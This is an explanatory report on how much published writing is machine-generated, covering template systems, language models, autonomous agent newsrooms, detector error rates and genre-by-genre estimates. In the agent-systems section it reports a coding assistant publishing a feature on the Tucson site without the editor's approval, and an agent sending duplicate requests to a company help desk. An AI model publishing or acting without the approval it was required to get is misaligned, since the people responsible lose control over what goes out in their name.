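# AI-generated text in publishing and journalism: which kinds of writing are automated first, and why

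## What generated text is and how publishers produce it

Generated text is published text whose wording was mainly produced by a machine, even if a person edited it afterwards. Publishers have used it for more than a decade. In the 2010s, the Associated Press and a few other newsrooms used software to write company earnings reports and minor sports results. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write new text in response to instructions, have since extended its use to product descriptions, rewritten press releases, council reports, guest opinion pieces and self-published novels. People still do almost all of some kinds of writing, including investigative reporting. Publishers and researchers give different reasons why some kinds of writing are automated before others.

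### Degrees of machine involvement

How much a machine contributes to a text varies widely, and most disputes over what counts as "AI-written" are about texts in the middle of the range.

| What the machine does | What the person does | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects spelling and grammar | Writes the text | AI-assisted |
| Shortens, or suggests wording | Writes the text, accepts or rejects changes | AI-assisted |
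| Translates | Writes the original | AI-assisted |
| Drafts from notes, a transcript or a press release | Supplies the material, perhaps edits | Generated |
| Writes from a topic or a data feed | Sets the topic or builds the system | Generated |

Text counts as generated when the person's job changes from writing it to reviewing what the system wrote. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a study of students' professional messages, describes five roles for AI, from "corrector" to "deliberator", and the change happens somewhere along that range. A reporter who types 600 words and has a model cut them to 400 is still the author, but one who pastes in a transcript and corrects the model's draft is a reviewer, no matter how carefully they correct it.

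*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) has a finer scale of six levels, running from wholly human text through autocomplete and single prompts to a multi-step pipeline. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes, and its "High AI-involved" class covers text in which a model structures and rewords what a person supplied. Much automated news belongs in that class, and this report counts it as generated text. Any single label simplifies, because a model may have rewritten one paragraph and left the next alone, so *MixDetect* (2026) tries to measure editing word by word.

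Amazon and the European Union require disclosure of generated text in different cases. The *Content Guidelines* for Amazon KDP, Amazon's self-publishing service, class a text as AI-generated if a tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". This matches the definition above, except that Amazon also counts machine translations as generated. Authors must tell Amazon about generated content but not about AI assistance. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that EU law requires publishers to label generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone has taken editorial responsibility. News organisations can use their existing review procedures to qualify for this exemption, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of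 AI-Generated Content*. A council report that a model drafted and an editor checked is therefore generated text, but it needs no label in the EU if someone has taken editorial responsibility for it.

### Template systems

A template system is software that inserts values from a database into prewritten sentences. It needs structured data, meaning information in fixed fields, such as scores, prices or temperatures. *PASS* (van der Lee, Krahmer and Wubben, 2017) describes how one such system writes Dutch football reports.

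For one match in their paper, the database holds the city (Groesbeek), the losing side (Dordrecht), the score (2-1), the attendance (1,022), and the scorer and minute of the last goal (Thoone, 88). One stored pattern has gaps for the city, score, loser and attendance, and another has gaps for the scorer and minute. Filled in and translated, the first reads, "In Groesbeek, a 2-1 victory against Dordrecht was achieved before 1022 attendees." The second, which appears further down, reads, "Thoone put the winning goal on the score board after 88 minutes."

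To choose patterns, the program works through a list of topics: title, result, final score, each goal and each booking. For each topic, it looks up all the patterns and discards those whose conditions the match does not meet, such as a pattern about a late equaliser when there wasn't one. It then picks one of the rest at random, giving more weight to patterns with more conditions, because human writers prefer specific wording to general wording.

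Van der Lee and colleagues took the sentence patterns for PASS, their football report system, from reports on club websites. They dropped roughly half of the sentences and categories they found there, partly because the match data lacked the information to fill them. A PASS report covers goals, missed penalties and cards, but not which side played better. It still contains opinions, because the system writes one version for each club's fans. Van Steen's equaliser is "well deserved" in one version and "lucky" in the other. The word "lucky" came from the sentence pattern, since the database has no field for luck.

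Publishers accepted such narrowness to keep control. *Template-free Data-to-Text Generation of Finnish Sports News* (2019) notes that the systems in use tended to rely on templates because these give users full control of the facts. In *Xiaomingbot*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2020) gave the same reason for a system at the Chinese company ByteDance. That system had by then written over 600,000 articles, some within seconds of the event.

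Errors in templated text usually come from a missing or bad value. In 2023 the Columbus Dispatch, a Gannett newspaper, ran a school football report whose first sentence had the raw field labels for the two teams' mascots in place of the names, according to KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*. Members of the public supplied the scores, and the reports mostly lacked players' names, according to TheWrap's *Gannett Pauses Use of AI-Written Stories After Brutal Social Media Pushback*. With templates, people do nearly all the work beforehand, when they write the patterns and rules. Each article then needs no labour, but a faulty rule repeats its mistake in the report of every match that triggers it.

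### Language models

A language model accepts ordinary text as input, so a publisher no longer needs a table of data. The model builds its output a word or part of a word at a time, each one a likely continuation of the instructions, the source document and the output so far. Its sentences aren't tied to specific lines of the source, unlike the gaps in a template, which are each tied to a data field. This lets the model produce many kinds of writing, but it also means the model often produces fluent text with no basis in the source. Even when given a table, models writing sports reports produce statements that are inaccurate or absent from the data, according to *Tree-of-Text* (2026).

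Nicholas De Leon, a senior reporter at Consumer Reports, runs a local site called Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time. Before the Tucson council meeting of December 1, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 turned the city's agenda packet into a preview for the site. De Leon's *Tucson Mayor & Council* (2026) covers Resolution 24219, an agreement with Pima County on a "Joint Firearms Technical Assistance Project", in four sentences: one on what the agreement would fund, one noting that the agenda gives no scope for the project, one calling gun violence a top concern for residents, and one warning that the item could pass without debate. The remark about the missing scope is useful, and a template could hardly have produced it. The line about residents' concerns would fit any city's firearms agreement and probably did not come from the packet. Another item is headed "Tucson Joins Statewide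 Emergency Water Pact", although the council would not vote on it for another six days. Nobody read the preview before it was published, as a note at the foot of the page tells readers.

De Leon does more for reports on what the council decided. A model drafted his *Tucson Council Freezes All Park Namings Rather Than Vote on Baldenegro Park* (2026) from an automatic transcript. He then reviewed and edited the draft with the help of a second model and published it the same evening. At the council meeting, the mayor first announced that a resolution to rename a park had failed 4–3, then corrected herself, saying that the vote had been on a motion to freeze all namings and that it had passed. A transcript contains both statements, and a draft could easily repeat the wrong one.

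De Leon checks such drafts against the transcript, according to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026), which is the work of an AI presenter under human review. But the transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, and this check will not catch a name that is wrong in the transcript. De Leon estimates that his meeting drafts are about 90% ready for publication, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (2026).

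The remaining human work therefore ranges from a full edit to nothing. Daily News lets people start a town newspaper and fill it with articles generated from public-meeting records. It had 45 publications in December 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*. Thirty-four had a human editor and eleven had none. One editor, a part-time contracts attorney, spends four to six hours a day on three of the papers.

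### Agent systems

An agent system is one or more language models that carry out a chain of steps, such as finding, writing and checking a story, with little human direction. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database of AI projects that lists about 30 news outlets built this way. At Redazione Zero, an Italian outlet, two agents running on models from different companies gather news separately each morning, and automated checks filter what they find. The system selects and writes stories under a published charter. Other models check the facts and can block an article, and a final model writes an editorial on the day's choices. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not see the stories before publication.

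An obituary in the Croatian outlet Moj Kraj shows how this chain can let an error through. The outlet's software monitors more than 2,000 sources and produces roughly 100 drafts a day, of which 20 to 30 score well enough to publish. The Sam Ellis Show recounts that when a film educator died, two sources disagreed about the day. The software checked the draft by looking for a source that agreed with it. It found one that supported Friday and missed the one that had Saturday, so the obituary ran with the wrong day. The publisher corrected it after the Croatian Film Association got in touch.

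Agents can also take wrong actions, while a template or a bare model can only produce wrong text. De Leon tested an agent on a video-game news site, and it sent two requests about the same story to a game company's merchandise help desk. On the Tucson site, a coding assistant published a feature on school closures without his specific approval, and its list included a school that the district had already removed.

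*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 6,000 examples drawn from real news and found that they retrieved relevant facts but struggled with planning and narrative. The models tested are more than a year old, so the weakness may have shrunk. *Robo-Reporters* (2026) compares four agent designs built on the same model. A team of researcher, writer and editor agents averaged 11.5 steps per task, while an agent that looped until it judged its own work satisfactory averaged 34.2.

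In the most automated outlets, people do their work before and after an article is produced. Salmeri decided in advance that Redazione Zero would carry no crime or court reporting and no medical advice, and he rules on complaints afterwards. The outlet had published four corrections by October 2026, one of them over a misread fact-check. At other outlets, people also take part in production. Ryan Merket, the founder of the American outlet RuntimeWire, spotted a disclosure about rogue AI agents at OpenAI and judged it to be news. His system did the rest, and a first version was up about six minutes after it received the transcript of a conference talk, three hours before Wired reported the disclosure.

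### The tasks behind a story

In November 2026 De Leon published a story on whether the retailer Costco was coming to Oro Valley, a town north of Tucson. AI helped write the story, but De Leon got the news himself by contacting the town, the developer and Costco. The town confirmed that it was in talks, the developer was open to a big store, and Costco declined to comment. No store had been announced, and a model could not have learned this information from any existing document.

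A news story takes at least six kinds of work: finding it, interviewing people, verifying their claims, writing the text, editing it and answering complaints after publication. AI can help with the other five without writing any of the text that readers see. When the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, surveyed British journalists in 2024, 49% used AI at least monthly for transcription or captions, 33% for translation and 30% for copy-editing. Only 10% used it for first drafts of articles. The survey is two years old and the levels have surely risen, but it shows how much a newsroom can use AI while people still write what it publishes. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an internal tool that searches the newspaper's archive, checks copy against the stylebook and analyses documents, none of which makes an article generated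 text.

Publishers that automate writing tend to divide the work along the same lines. The Belgian group Mediahuis has been testing a chain of AI agents for what it calls "first-line" news: some choose stories from a database of material from parliaments, wire agencies and companies, and others write, find pictures, and check for legal problems and factual errors before a person publishes the story. The group's 2,000 journalists still do the door-knocking and interviewing, according to Tobitt in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*. An executive at the American chain McClatchy drew up a similar list of work that is "difficult to replicate", which included sources, investigation, verification and judgement. The chain was cutting reporters at the time, including the one who covered city hall in Tacoma, and Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists,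 McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, found staff who doubted that the list was sincere.

Each genre combines these tasks in different proportions. A routine weather report is nearly all writing, since the forecast arrives as data and there is nobody to interview. An investigation may take months of finding, interviewing and verifying before anyone drafts a paragraph. An opinion piece needs little finding, but it needs a person who holds the opinion. A machine that only writes saves most of the labour in a weather report but little in an investigation, which helps explain why weather reports are automated and investigations are not. The share of writing can't be the whole explanation, because novels are almost entirely writing and editing but were not among the first genres to be automated.

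Five explanations compete to account for the order:

- **Ready source material.** Machines take over first where the facts already exist in usable form, as a results table, a press release or a transcript.
- **Money.** Publishers automate the texts that earn too little to pay a writer.
- **Responsibility for errors.** Writing stays human where a mistake could do serious harm and someone has to answer for it.
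- **The wish for a human author.** Genres hold out where readers care that a person wrote the text.
- **Model quality.** Genres hold out only until models can write them well enough, so the easy ones go first.

A routine weather report fits all five explanations, so it can't help us choose between them. Self-published novels are a better test. Most earn little and a factual error in one harms nobody, but there is no results table to work from, and readers might be expected to care who wrote them. If machines write a large share of these novels, that counts against the first and fourth explanations.

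## How much published writing is generated, genre by genre

The best estimate is that more than half of the new ebooks listed on Amazon in 2025 contained machine-written text. The figure was below 1% in the news pages of three national US newspapers that summer. Most other genres fall in between, though some estimates are two or three years old and a few genres are missing from the large studies.

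Nearly all the figures come from AI detectors, programs that estimate from wording alone whether a machine wrote a text. Most of the studies below used some version of Pangram, a detector made by Pangram Labs.

### Correcting for detector error

A detector can err in two directions. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and its specificity is the share that it rightly leaves alone, so the two add up to 100%. Its sensitivity is the share of generated texts that it catches. The flagged texts are therefore a mixture:

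flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the largest newspaper audit, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 9.1% of them. To check for false positives, they also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five, which puts its specificity at 99.9%. Its sensitivity on real newspaper articles is unknown, but if it is 90%, the true share is (0.091 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.090 / 0.899, or about 10.0%, which is close to the flagged share because the detector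 makes few mistakes.

A single flag is less reliable where generated text is rare. With these error rates, about one flag in a hundred would be false across the whole newspaper sample. In the news pages of the national papers, where Pangram flagged 0.71%, about one in seven would be false. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the matter as unresolved.

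Estimates of Pangram's false positive rate vary. Its makers report 0.001% on news, while the marketing agency Graphite measured 1.8% on web articles dated before ChatGPT's release, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. The higher figure probably doesn't hold for newspapers. If it did, their corrected share would fall from 10.0% to 8.3%, and every flag in the national news pages could be a mistake. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer version of Pangram on 20,100 pages that a web archive had captured before 2022, and it flagged two. Graphite relied on the date printed on each page, but the text may have been replaced since then. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who appeared to have republished older stories in an AI-edited form.

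It is harder to measure how often detectors miss AI-generated text. Graphite had three language models write 2,000 articles each, and Pangram missed 1.4% of them on average. But Graphite did not test AI-generated drafts that a person had rewritten, which is the kind of text a newsroom is likely to publish. Detectors also give different results on published articles. Of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated, a rival detector, GPTZero, labelled 108 as human-written.

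### Newspapers

Russell and colleagues collected their articles from the websites of 1,528 US newspapers between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Two of those colleagues, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote Pangram's technical report, so the check against old opinion pieces matters. Few flagged articles carried any disclosure of AI use, and a sample of them contained far more factual errors than unflagged ones.

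Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. "Mixed" is meant for texts in which some passages look human and others machine-written. The label cannot distinguish a machine's draft that a reporter half rewrote from a reporter's draft that a machine half polished. The machine-written part may also come from someone other than the reporter. Pangram judged one article in a Californian paper to be human-written, but it contained a quotation that looked generated, probably because the source had used AI to write the statement. The researchers also counted as mixed any text that Pangram rated only "possibly" or "likely" AI, so some mixed labels reflect the detector's uncertainty. Before any correction, generated text in the strict sense therefore made up somewhere between 5% and 9% of these articles.

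The rates differ widely by subject. Multiplying them by each subject's share of the sample gives a rough count of flagged articles.

| Subject | Flagged | Articles in sample (approx.) | Flagged articles (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | 27.7% | 1,400 | 390 |
| Science and technology | 16.1% | 1,800 | 290 |
| Health | 11.7% | 7,000 | 820 |
| Religion | 5.3% | 1,400 | 70 |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% | 20,300 | 1,060 |
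| Conflict and war | 4.3% | 1,000 | 40 |

Weather has the highest rate, but the papers published more than twice as many flagged crime stories as flagged weather reports because they publish far more crime stories overall. The six subjects together account for only about a sixth of the flagged articles. The rest are spread over larger subjects such as politics, business, sport and the arts.

The weather figure needs care because most of the flagged weather reports in the audit may be alerts from one company, Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites. The company openly says it uses AI for weather, and Pangram flagged 81% of its weather articles. The byline "Advance Local Weather Alerts" appears on 404 of the duplicated articles in the sample.

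Some of the flagged weather items may not involve language models. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the local radio and broadcast items its detectors had flagged, and some seemed to be templated forecasts or subscription advertisements. Newsrooms could generate templated forecasts automatically long before ChatGPT, so the 27.7% figure is better evidence that weather coverage is heavily automated than that language models wrote it.

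Russell and colleagues used opinion pieces to test whether the other differences could come from a detector that is more likely to flag some subjects. Pangram flagged 5 of 4,344 pieces from 2022, with no significant difference between subjects. It flagged 267 of 7,932 from 2025, and the subjects differed sharply. Five flags are too few to reveal a subtle bias, but a large bias in any common subject would have produced more. Few opinion pieces are about weather, so the test doesn't show whether the weather figure is biased. A language model assigned the subject labels, which matched human judgement 77% of the time. Labelling errors make subjects look more alike, so the true gaps between them are probably wider.

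Subject matters less than who owns the paper. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at both Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owned the Washington Post. The heavily flagged subjects also differed between chains. They were science and technology (67.7%) and lifestyle (55.7%) at Boone, sport (37.8%) at CherryRoad, and foreign policy (15.4%) at Lee Enterprises. Genre alone can't easily explain these differences, because the same kind of article can be mostly generated at one company and almost wholly human-written at another.

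At newspapers with a print circulation below 100,000, 9.3% of articles were flagged, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. The gap is smaller when each newspaper counts equally. Small papers then have a mean of 8.5% and a median of 2.9%, and large papers have a mean of 5.0% and a median of 1.8%. So a minority of small papers generate many of their articles, while the typical small paper is not very different from the typical large one. The comparison included only 24 large papers.

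Language made a bigger difference. Pangram flagged 8.0% of English articles and 31.0% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation of human reporting probably doesn't explain the 31% on its own. When the researchers had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, Pangram's AI scores fell by 13 percentage points on average, and translation hid AI use far more often than it caused a false flag. However, the test covered only one translation model.

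All these numbers describe the summer of 2025. Given how fast generated text has spread elsewhere since then, the present share is probably higher.

### Opinion pieces

Opinion writing looks like an unlikely candidate for automation, since its value is supposed to lie in whose opinion it is. Russell and colleagues analysed 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. For June to September 2025, they compared opinion directly with news from the same three papers:

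| Newspaper | Opinion flagged | News flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% |

The gap between opinion and news is tenfold at the Post but less than twofold at the Times. Guests wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists stayed below 0.5%. The gap may therefore largely reflect the difference between outside writers and staff.

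Pangram labeled about 86% of the flagged pieces in both sections as mixed, and roughly 0.6% of all opinion pieces and 0.1% of all news articles as fully generated. It would flag about 0.1% of articles by mistake, so the news figure is not evidence that the three papers published any fully generated news. The evidence is stronger for opinion pieces, but much of the 4.56% flagged may be AI-assisted text, such as a senator's own draft that a model polished.

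AI-written opinion pieces appear to have increased more at local and college newspapers than at major ones. Ansari and colleagues gathered about 16,800 opinion pieces published in the three groups between 2020 and November 2024, and counted a piece as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors agreed. After ChatGPT's release, the share counted as AI-written rose about tenfold at local papers, almost ninefold at college papers, and less at major ones. Because the starting share was essentially the detectors' error rate, these multiples are a poor guide to how many pieces were AI-written. The order of the groups does fit the newspaper audit.

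### Books

For ebooks, the detector's results can be checked against the growth in new titles. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted new English-language titles in all 30 of Amazon's ebook categories. The monthly total held at around 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. If people were still writing as many books as before and AI accounted for the rest, about two thirds of the late-2025 titles would be AI books.

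The same study also ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles, counting a book as AI if Pangram rated its preview anything less than fully human. The share of AI books was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. These results nearly match those from the study's other method, which is quite different.

Unlike the newspaper articles, few of the books also mix human and AI text. Pangram rated only about 5% of the previews as partly AI, and nearly all the others as entirely human or entirely machine-written, so few of these titles can be the work of writers who used a model for light editing. However, the previews come from the start of each book. When Ansari and colleagues scored AI-written opinion pieces sentence by sentence, the openings looked the most machine-written and the endings the least. If ebooks follow the same pattern,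 some titles counted as AI may have a generated introduction and human chapters.

The number of titles grew fastest in practical nonfiction. Reimers and Waldfogel found 9.1 times as many travel titles in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022. The ratio was 6.9 for sports and outdoors, 5.3 for self-help and 4.5 for computers and technology, compared with 1.5 for comics and graphic novels.

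Travel had the highest share of books containing AI-generated text, followed by computing, business, cookbooks, sport, health and self-help. Comics had the lowest. Children's books, romance, general fiction, mystery, and science fiction and fantasy were all among the eight lowest of the 30 categories. Growth in a category's output is only a rough guide to its AI share. Romance output tripled, but its AI share was still among the lowest, while business output grew by a factor of 1.6 and its AI share was among the highest.

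Self-published novels were supposed to help decide between the explanations, but the evidence from them is mixed so far. Fiction clearly ranks below nonfiction, though its share of AI-generated text is not necessarily low. The study also covered eight narrow categories, four of them fiction (romantasy, fantasy, alternative history and mysteries with women detectives). Across all eight, more than 40% of the books by writers who had published nothing before 2023 contained AI-generated text, against about 10% for returning writers. Newcomers also used AI much more than established writers on the opinion pages.

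The boom in AI books is confined to Amazon and to self-publishing. US copyright registrations have not risen comparably, and the number of new ISBNs, the identifiers that traditional publishers buy for their books, fell between 2023 and 2024. The shares are also based on the number of titles, and AI books attract far fewer readers each.

### Press releases, job advertisements and product listings

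Press releases matter both as a genre and as raw material for other genres. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement. It estimates the share of machine-written text in a large collection, unlike the studies above, which label individual documents. Human and machine writing use words at different rates, so the paper finds the mix of the two that best reproduces the collection's overall word frequencies. A figure of 20% could therefore mean that one release in five is generated, or that every release is partly generated.

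By September 2024, this share was 23.8% on the distribution service Newswire and about 16% on PR Newswire, a separate company that tends to serve larger corporations. On both, it rose fast during 2023 and then levelled off. The method showed 2–3% even before ChatGPT, so the true values may be slightly lower. But Liang and colleagues note that newer models may produce text that is harder to tell from human prose, in which case the levelling-off would be partly an illusion. In press releases from the United Nations' country teams, the share reached 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024 and was still rising slowly.

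A more recent survey, PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025), covered nearly 1,000 people in the industry. The 57% figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it also counts people who only ask a chatbot for a few possible headlines, but it does suggest that the 2024 shares are out of date.

The data for job advertisements are older still, from October 2023. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI generated about 5–10% of the text in LinkedIn postings from small companies, and up to 15% for some kinds of job at firms founded after 2015. Across companies of all sizes, the share was only 3–4%. Large firms often repost the same advertisement, which leaves less new text to generate.

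Product descriptions are one of the most familiar uses of generated text, and it is plausible that a high share of them are generated, but neither Liang and colleagues nor any of the studies of the web measured them separately. They are hard to measure because many are only a sentence or two long, and detectors need longer passages. The version of Pangram that Visokay and colleagues used requires at least 50 words, and they left out every page with fewer than 500 characters of text.

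### Why estimates for the web disagree

Headlines in 2026 put the AI-generated share of the internet at a half, a quarter or a tenth. All three estimates use pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular snapshots of the web.

Graphite found that 49.9% of new articles were primarily AI-generated in the first quarter of 2026. In a Pew Research Center essay, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI on 10% of English-language web pages in July. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August.

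| Estimate | What it counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, newer pages | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues, English only | English pages of any age with at least 500 characters | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues, all pages | The same, in every language | about 24% |
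| Bestvater and colleagues, all pages | English pages of any age | 10% |

The age of the pages makes the largest difference. Graphite counts what people publish now, while the Pew essay counts everything still online, including pages from 2009. When Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages dated after ChatGPT's release, their figure rose from 10% to 35%. The higher figure is less reliable because, according to Pew's methodology, only 10–15% of pages carry a date and these are not a random selection.

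Graphite's sample is also narrower because it includes only pages marked up as articles, which leaves out shop pages, club sites and government forms. Some of those may contain little generated text, since the Pew share in 2026 was about 1% on .edu and .gov sites, compared with about 9% on .com sites.

The two sources also define AI text differently. Graphite counts an article only if more than half of it appears to be AI-generated, while the Pew essay counts any page that scores at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). The Pew essay's looser definition should produce a higher figure, but its figure is lower, so the choice of pages must have a larger effect than the definition.

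The hardest gap to explain is between 10% and 32.8%. Both figures cover English pages of all ages and come from the same free version of Pangram, one month apart. One difference is that Pew did not correct its 10% for detection errors. This version caught 72% of fully generated English text in one set of test articles, and it flagged about 1% of the Pew pages from before ChatGPT. Putting those rates into the formula raises Pew's 10% to only about 13%.

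A second difference is that Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, which left 58% of the archive. If none of the dropped pages were generated, removing them would raise the 13% to about 22%. The remaining 11 points may come from the cut-off score. The cut-off Visokay and colleagues used wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English-only pages, against about 1% for Pew's, which suggests that it was also more likely to flag generated ones. This reconstruction is rough, but it shows how three defensible choices can together triple an estimate.

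Visokay and colleagues give a narrow range of 22.9% to 24.4% for their overall estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on how much their detector misses. In tests, it caught only 36% of AI-generated texts in languages other than English, so each correct flag there has to represent nearly three AI-generated pages. They added a second detector, Binoculars, for English pages. Its sensitivity and specificity on those pages added up to almost exactly 100%, which is no better than guessing and would make the denominator of the correction formula close to zero, so in practice the estimate depends on the first detector alone.

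The studies also report different trends, which can both be correct. Graphite found that the generated share of new articles has been flat for five quarters, while Visokay and colleagues found that the generated share of all pages was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before 2025. If half of all new articles are generated, adding them to an archive once written by humans raises the overall share each year, even if the share of new articles stays flat. The generated share of other kinds of pages may also be catching up with that of articles.

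As with newspapers, AI text is more common on less prominent websites. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least-connected ones. English web pages are almost twice as likely to contain AI text as pages without any English, whereas in US newspapers the rate was higher for non-English articles. The high rate in Spanish-language papers may therefore reflect how small American newsrooms work rather than anything about writing in Spanish.

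### The order of genres

The table ranks genres by the latest measured share of writing that is AI-generated. The measurements date from 2023 to 2026, and some are shares of documents while others are shares of text, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily change.

| Genre | Share | Date | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Amazon ebooks | Over 60% of titles | 2025 | Strong: the growth in titles and the detector agree (Reimers and Waldfogel) |
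| New English web articles | About 50% | Early 2026 | Good: three detectors agree, but many genres are lumped together (Graphite) |
| Newspaper weather reports | 27.7% | Summer 2025 | Weak: few articles, perhaps mostly one owner's, and possibly some templates (Russell and colleagues) |
| Corporate press releases | 16–24% of text | Late 2024 | Fair: very large sample, but old (Liang and colleagues) |
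| Newspaper science and technology | 16.1% | Summer 2025 | Fair: about 1,800 articles (Russell and colleagues) |
| United Nations press releases | 13.7% of text | Late 2024 | Fair: old (Liang and colleagues) |
| Newspaper health coverage | 11.7% | Summer 2025 | Good: about 7,000 articles (Russell and colleagues) |
| Small firms' job advertisements | 5–10% of text | Late 2023 | Weak: three years old (Liang and colleagues) |
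| Newspaper crime, religion and war | 4–5% | Summer 2025 | Good for crime, fair for the other two (Russell and colleagues) |
| Opinion in three national papers | 4.6% | Summer 2025 | Good, but most flagged pieces are mixed (Russell and colleagues) |
| News in the same three papers | 0.7% | Summer 2025 | Good, but perhaps one flag in seven is false (Russell and colleagues) |
| Product listings | No figure | – | None: not measured separately in these studies |
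| Investigative reporting | No figure | – | None: the nearest guide is national news |
| Traditionally published books | No figure | – | Indirect: no surge in ISBNs or copyright registrations (Reimers and Waldfogel) |

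## The view that ready source material decides

A publisher can't rely on details that a machine makes up, so every fact in a generated text has to come from the material the machine was given. If that material already exists for some other purpose, as a weather forecast does, the machine can do the whole job. On this view, genres with such material will be automated first. An exposé of a care home needs a reporter to find out what happened, because only the residents and staff know.

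The argument derives from one in labour economics. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, argues that computers had replaced some kinds of work and not others because they follow explicit rules. On this account, computers take over "routine" tasks, meaning those that people can spell out completely, such as record-keeping. People keep the tasks that they can do without being able to say exactly how, such as persuading someone.

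Andreas Graefe applied much the same idea to newsrooms in his *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016). He wrote that automation suited repetitive topics with clean, structured data, and that algorithms could not ask questions or establish why something had happened. In *Automating the News* (2019), Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, likewise treated the supply of data as a main limit on automated writing.

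### Automated news from 2014

In the second half of 2014, the Associated Press (AP) began to automate its reports on companies' quarterly earnings. Zacks Investment Research supplied the figures, and software from Automated Insights turned them into text. AP reporters had been writing 300 such stories a quarter, according to Poynter (2014), or about 400 by later accounts. The software was producing 3,000 a quarter by January 2015 and more than 4,000 by the end of that year.

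Simmons (2017) reproduces one of these stories, about Inventure Foods, a snack maker in Phoenix. The company lost $2.6 million in the third quarter of 2016, or 13 cents a share, when analysts had expected earnings of 3 cents. Its revenue was $66.5 million, against a forecast of $74.7 million. The software only had to compare two numbers to write that the results "missed Wall Street expectations", though the phrase reads like a judgement. The story gives no reason for the loss, probably the first thing a reporter would have asked about.

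Philana Patterson, the AP's assistant business editor, told Talking Biz News that testing had turned up "a fair number of errors". The agency and its suppliers changed the process to stop them recurring, and by early 2015 Patterson described mistakes as rare. Automated Insights, which was selling the software, announced in a release carried by Poynter (2015) that the stories had far fewer errors than those written by hand.

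The remaining errors could be large. Graefe describes a 2015 report that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when they had in fact more than doubled. Netflix had split each share into seven, and the software compared the new price with the old one.

Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu used the AP's rollout to test whether automated articles affected investors. Because the AP added companies in stages, the researchers could compare those that already had automated coverage with those still waiting for it. Their sample was 2,433 smaller firms whose earnings the AP had not covered before. Once the articles began, trading in a firm's shares in the two days after an earnings announcement rose by 11% on average, according to Simmons. An earlier account of the study, Nieman Lab's *The AP’s automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016), gives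 a figure of about 38%, so it is more certain that trading rose than by how much.

The articles came out hours after each company's own press release and contained only information that was already public, yet investors evidently found them useful. This shows that a text compiled entirely from existing material can still be worth publishing.

Other newsrooms chose similar subjects. The Los Angeles Times had a program called Quakebot, which turned US Geological Survey alerts into short drafts giving an earthquake's magnitude, place, time and depth, for an editor to approve. When an earthquake shook the city early one morning in March 2014, the paper published a story in about three minutes. The Washington Post's system, Heliograf, wrote some 300 short items on the 2016 Olympics in Rio and then covered nearly 500 races in that November's elections. Medal tables and vote counts, like earthquake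 alerts, come from an official body in the same format every time.

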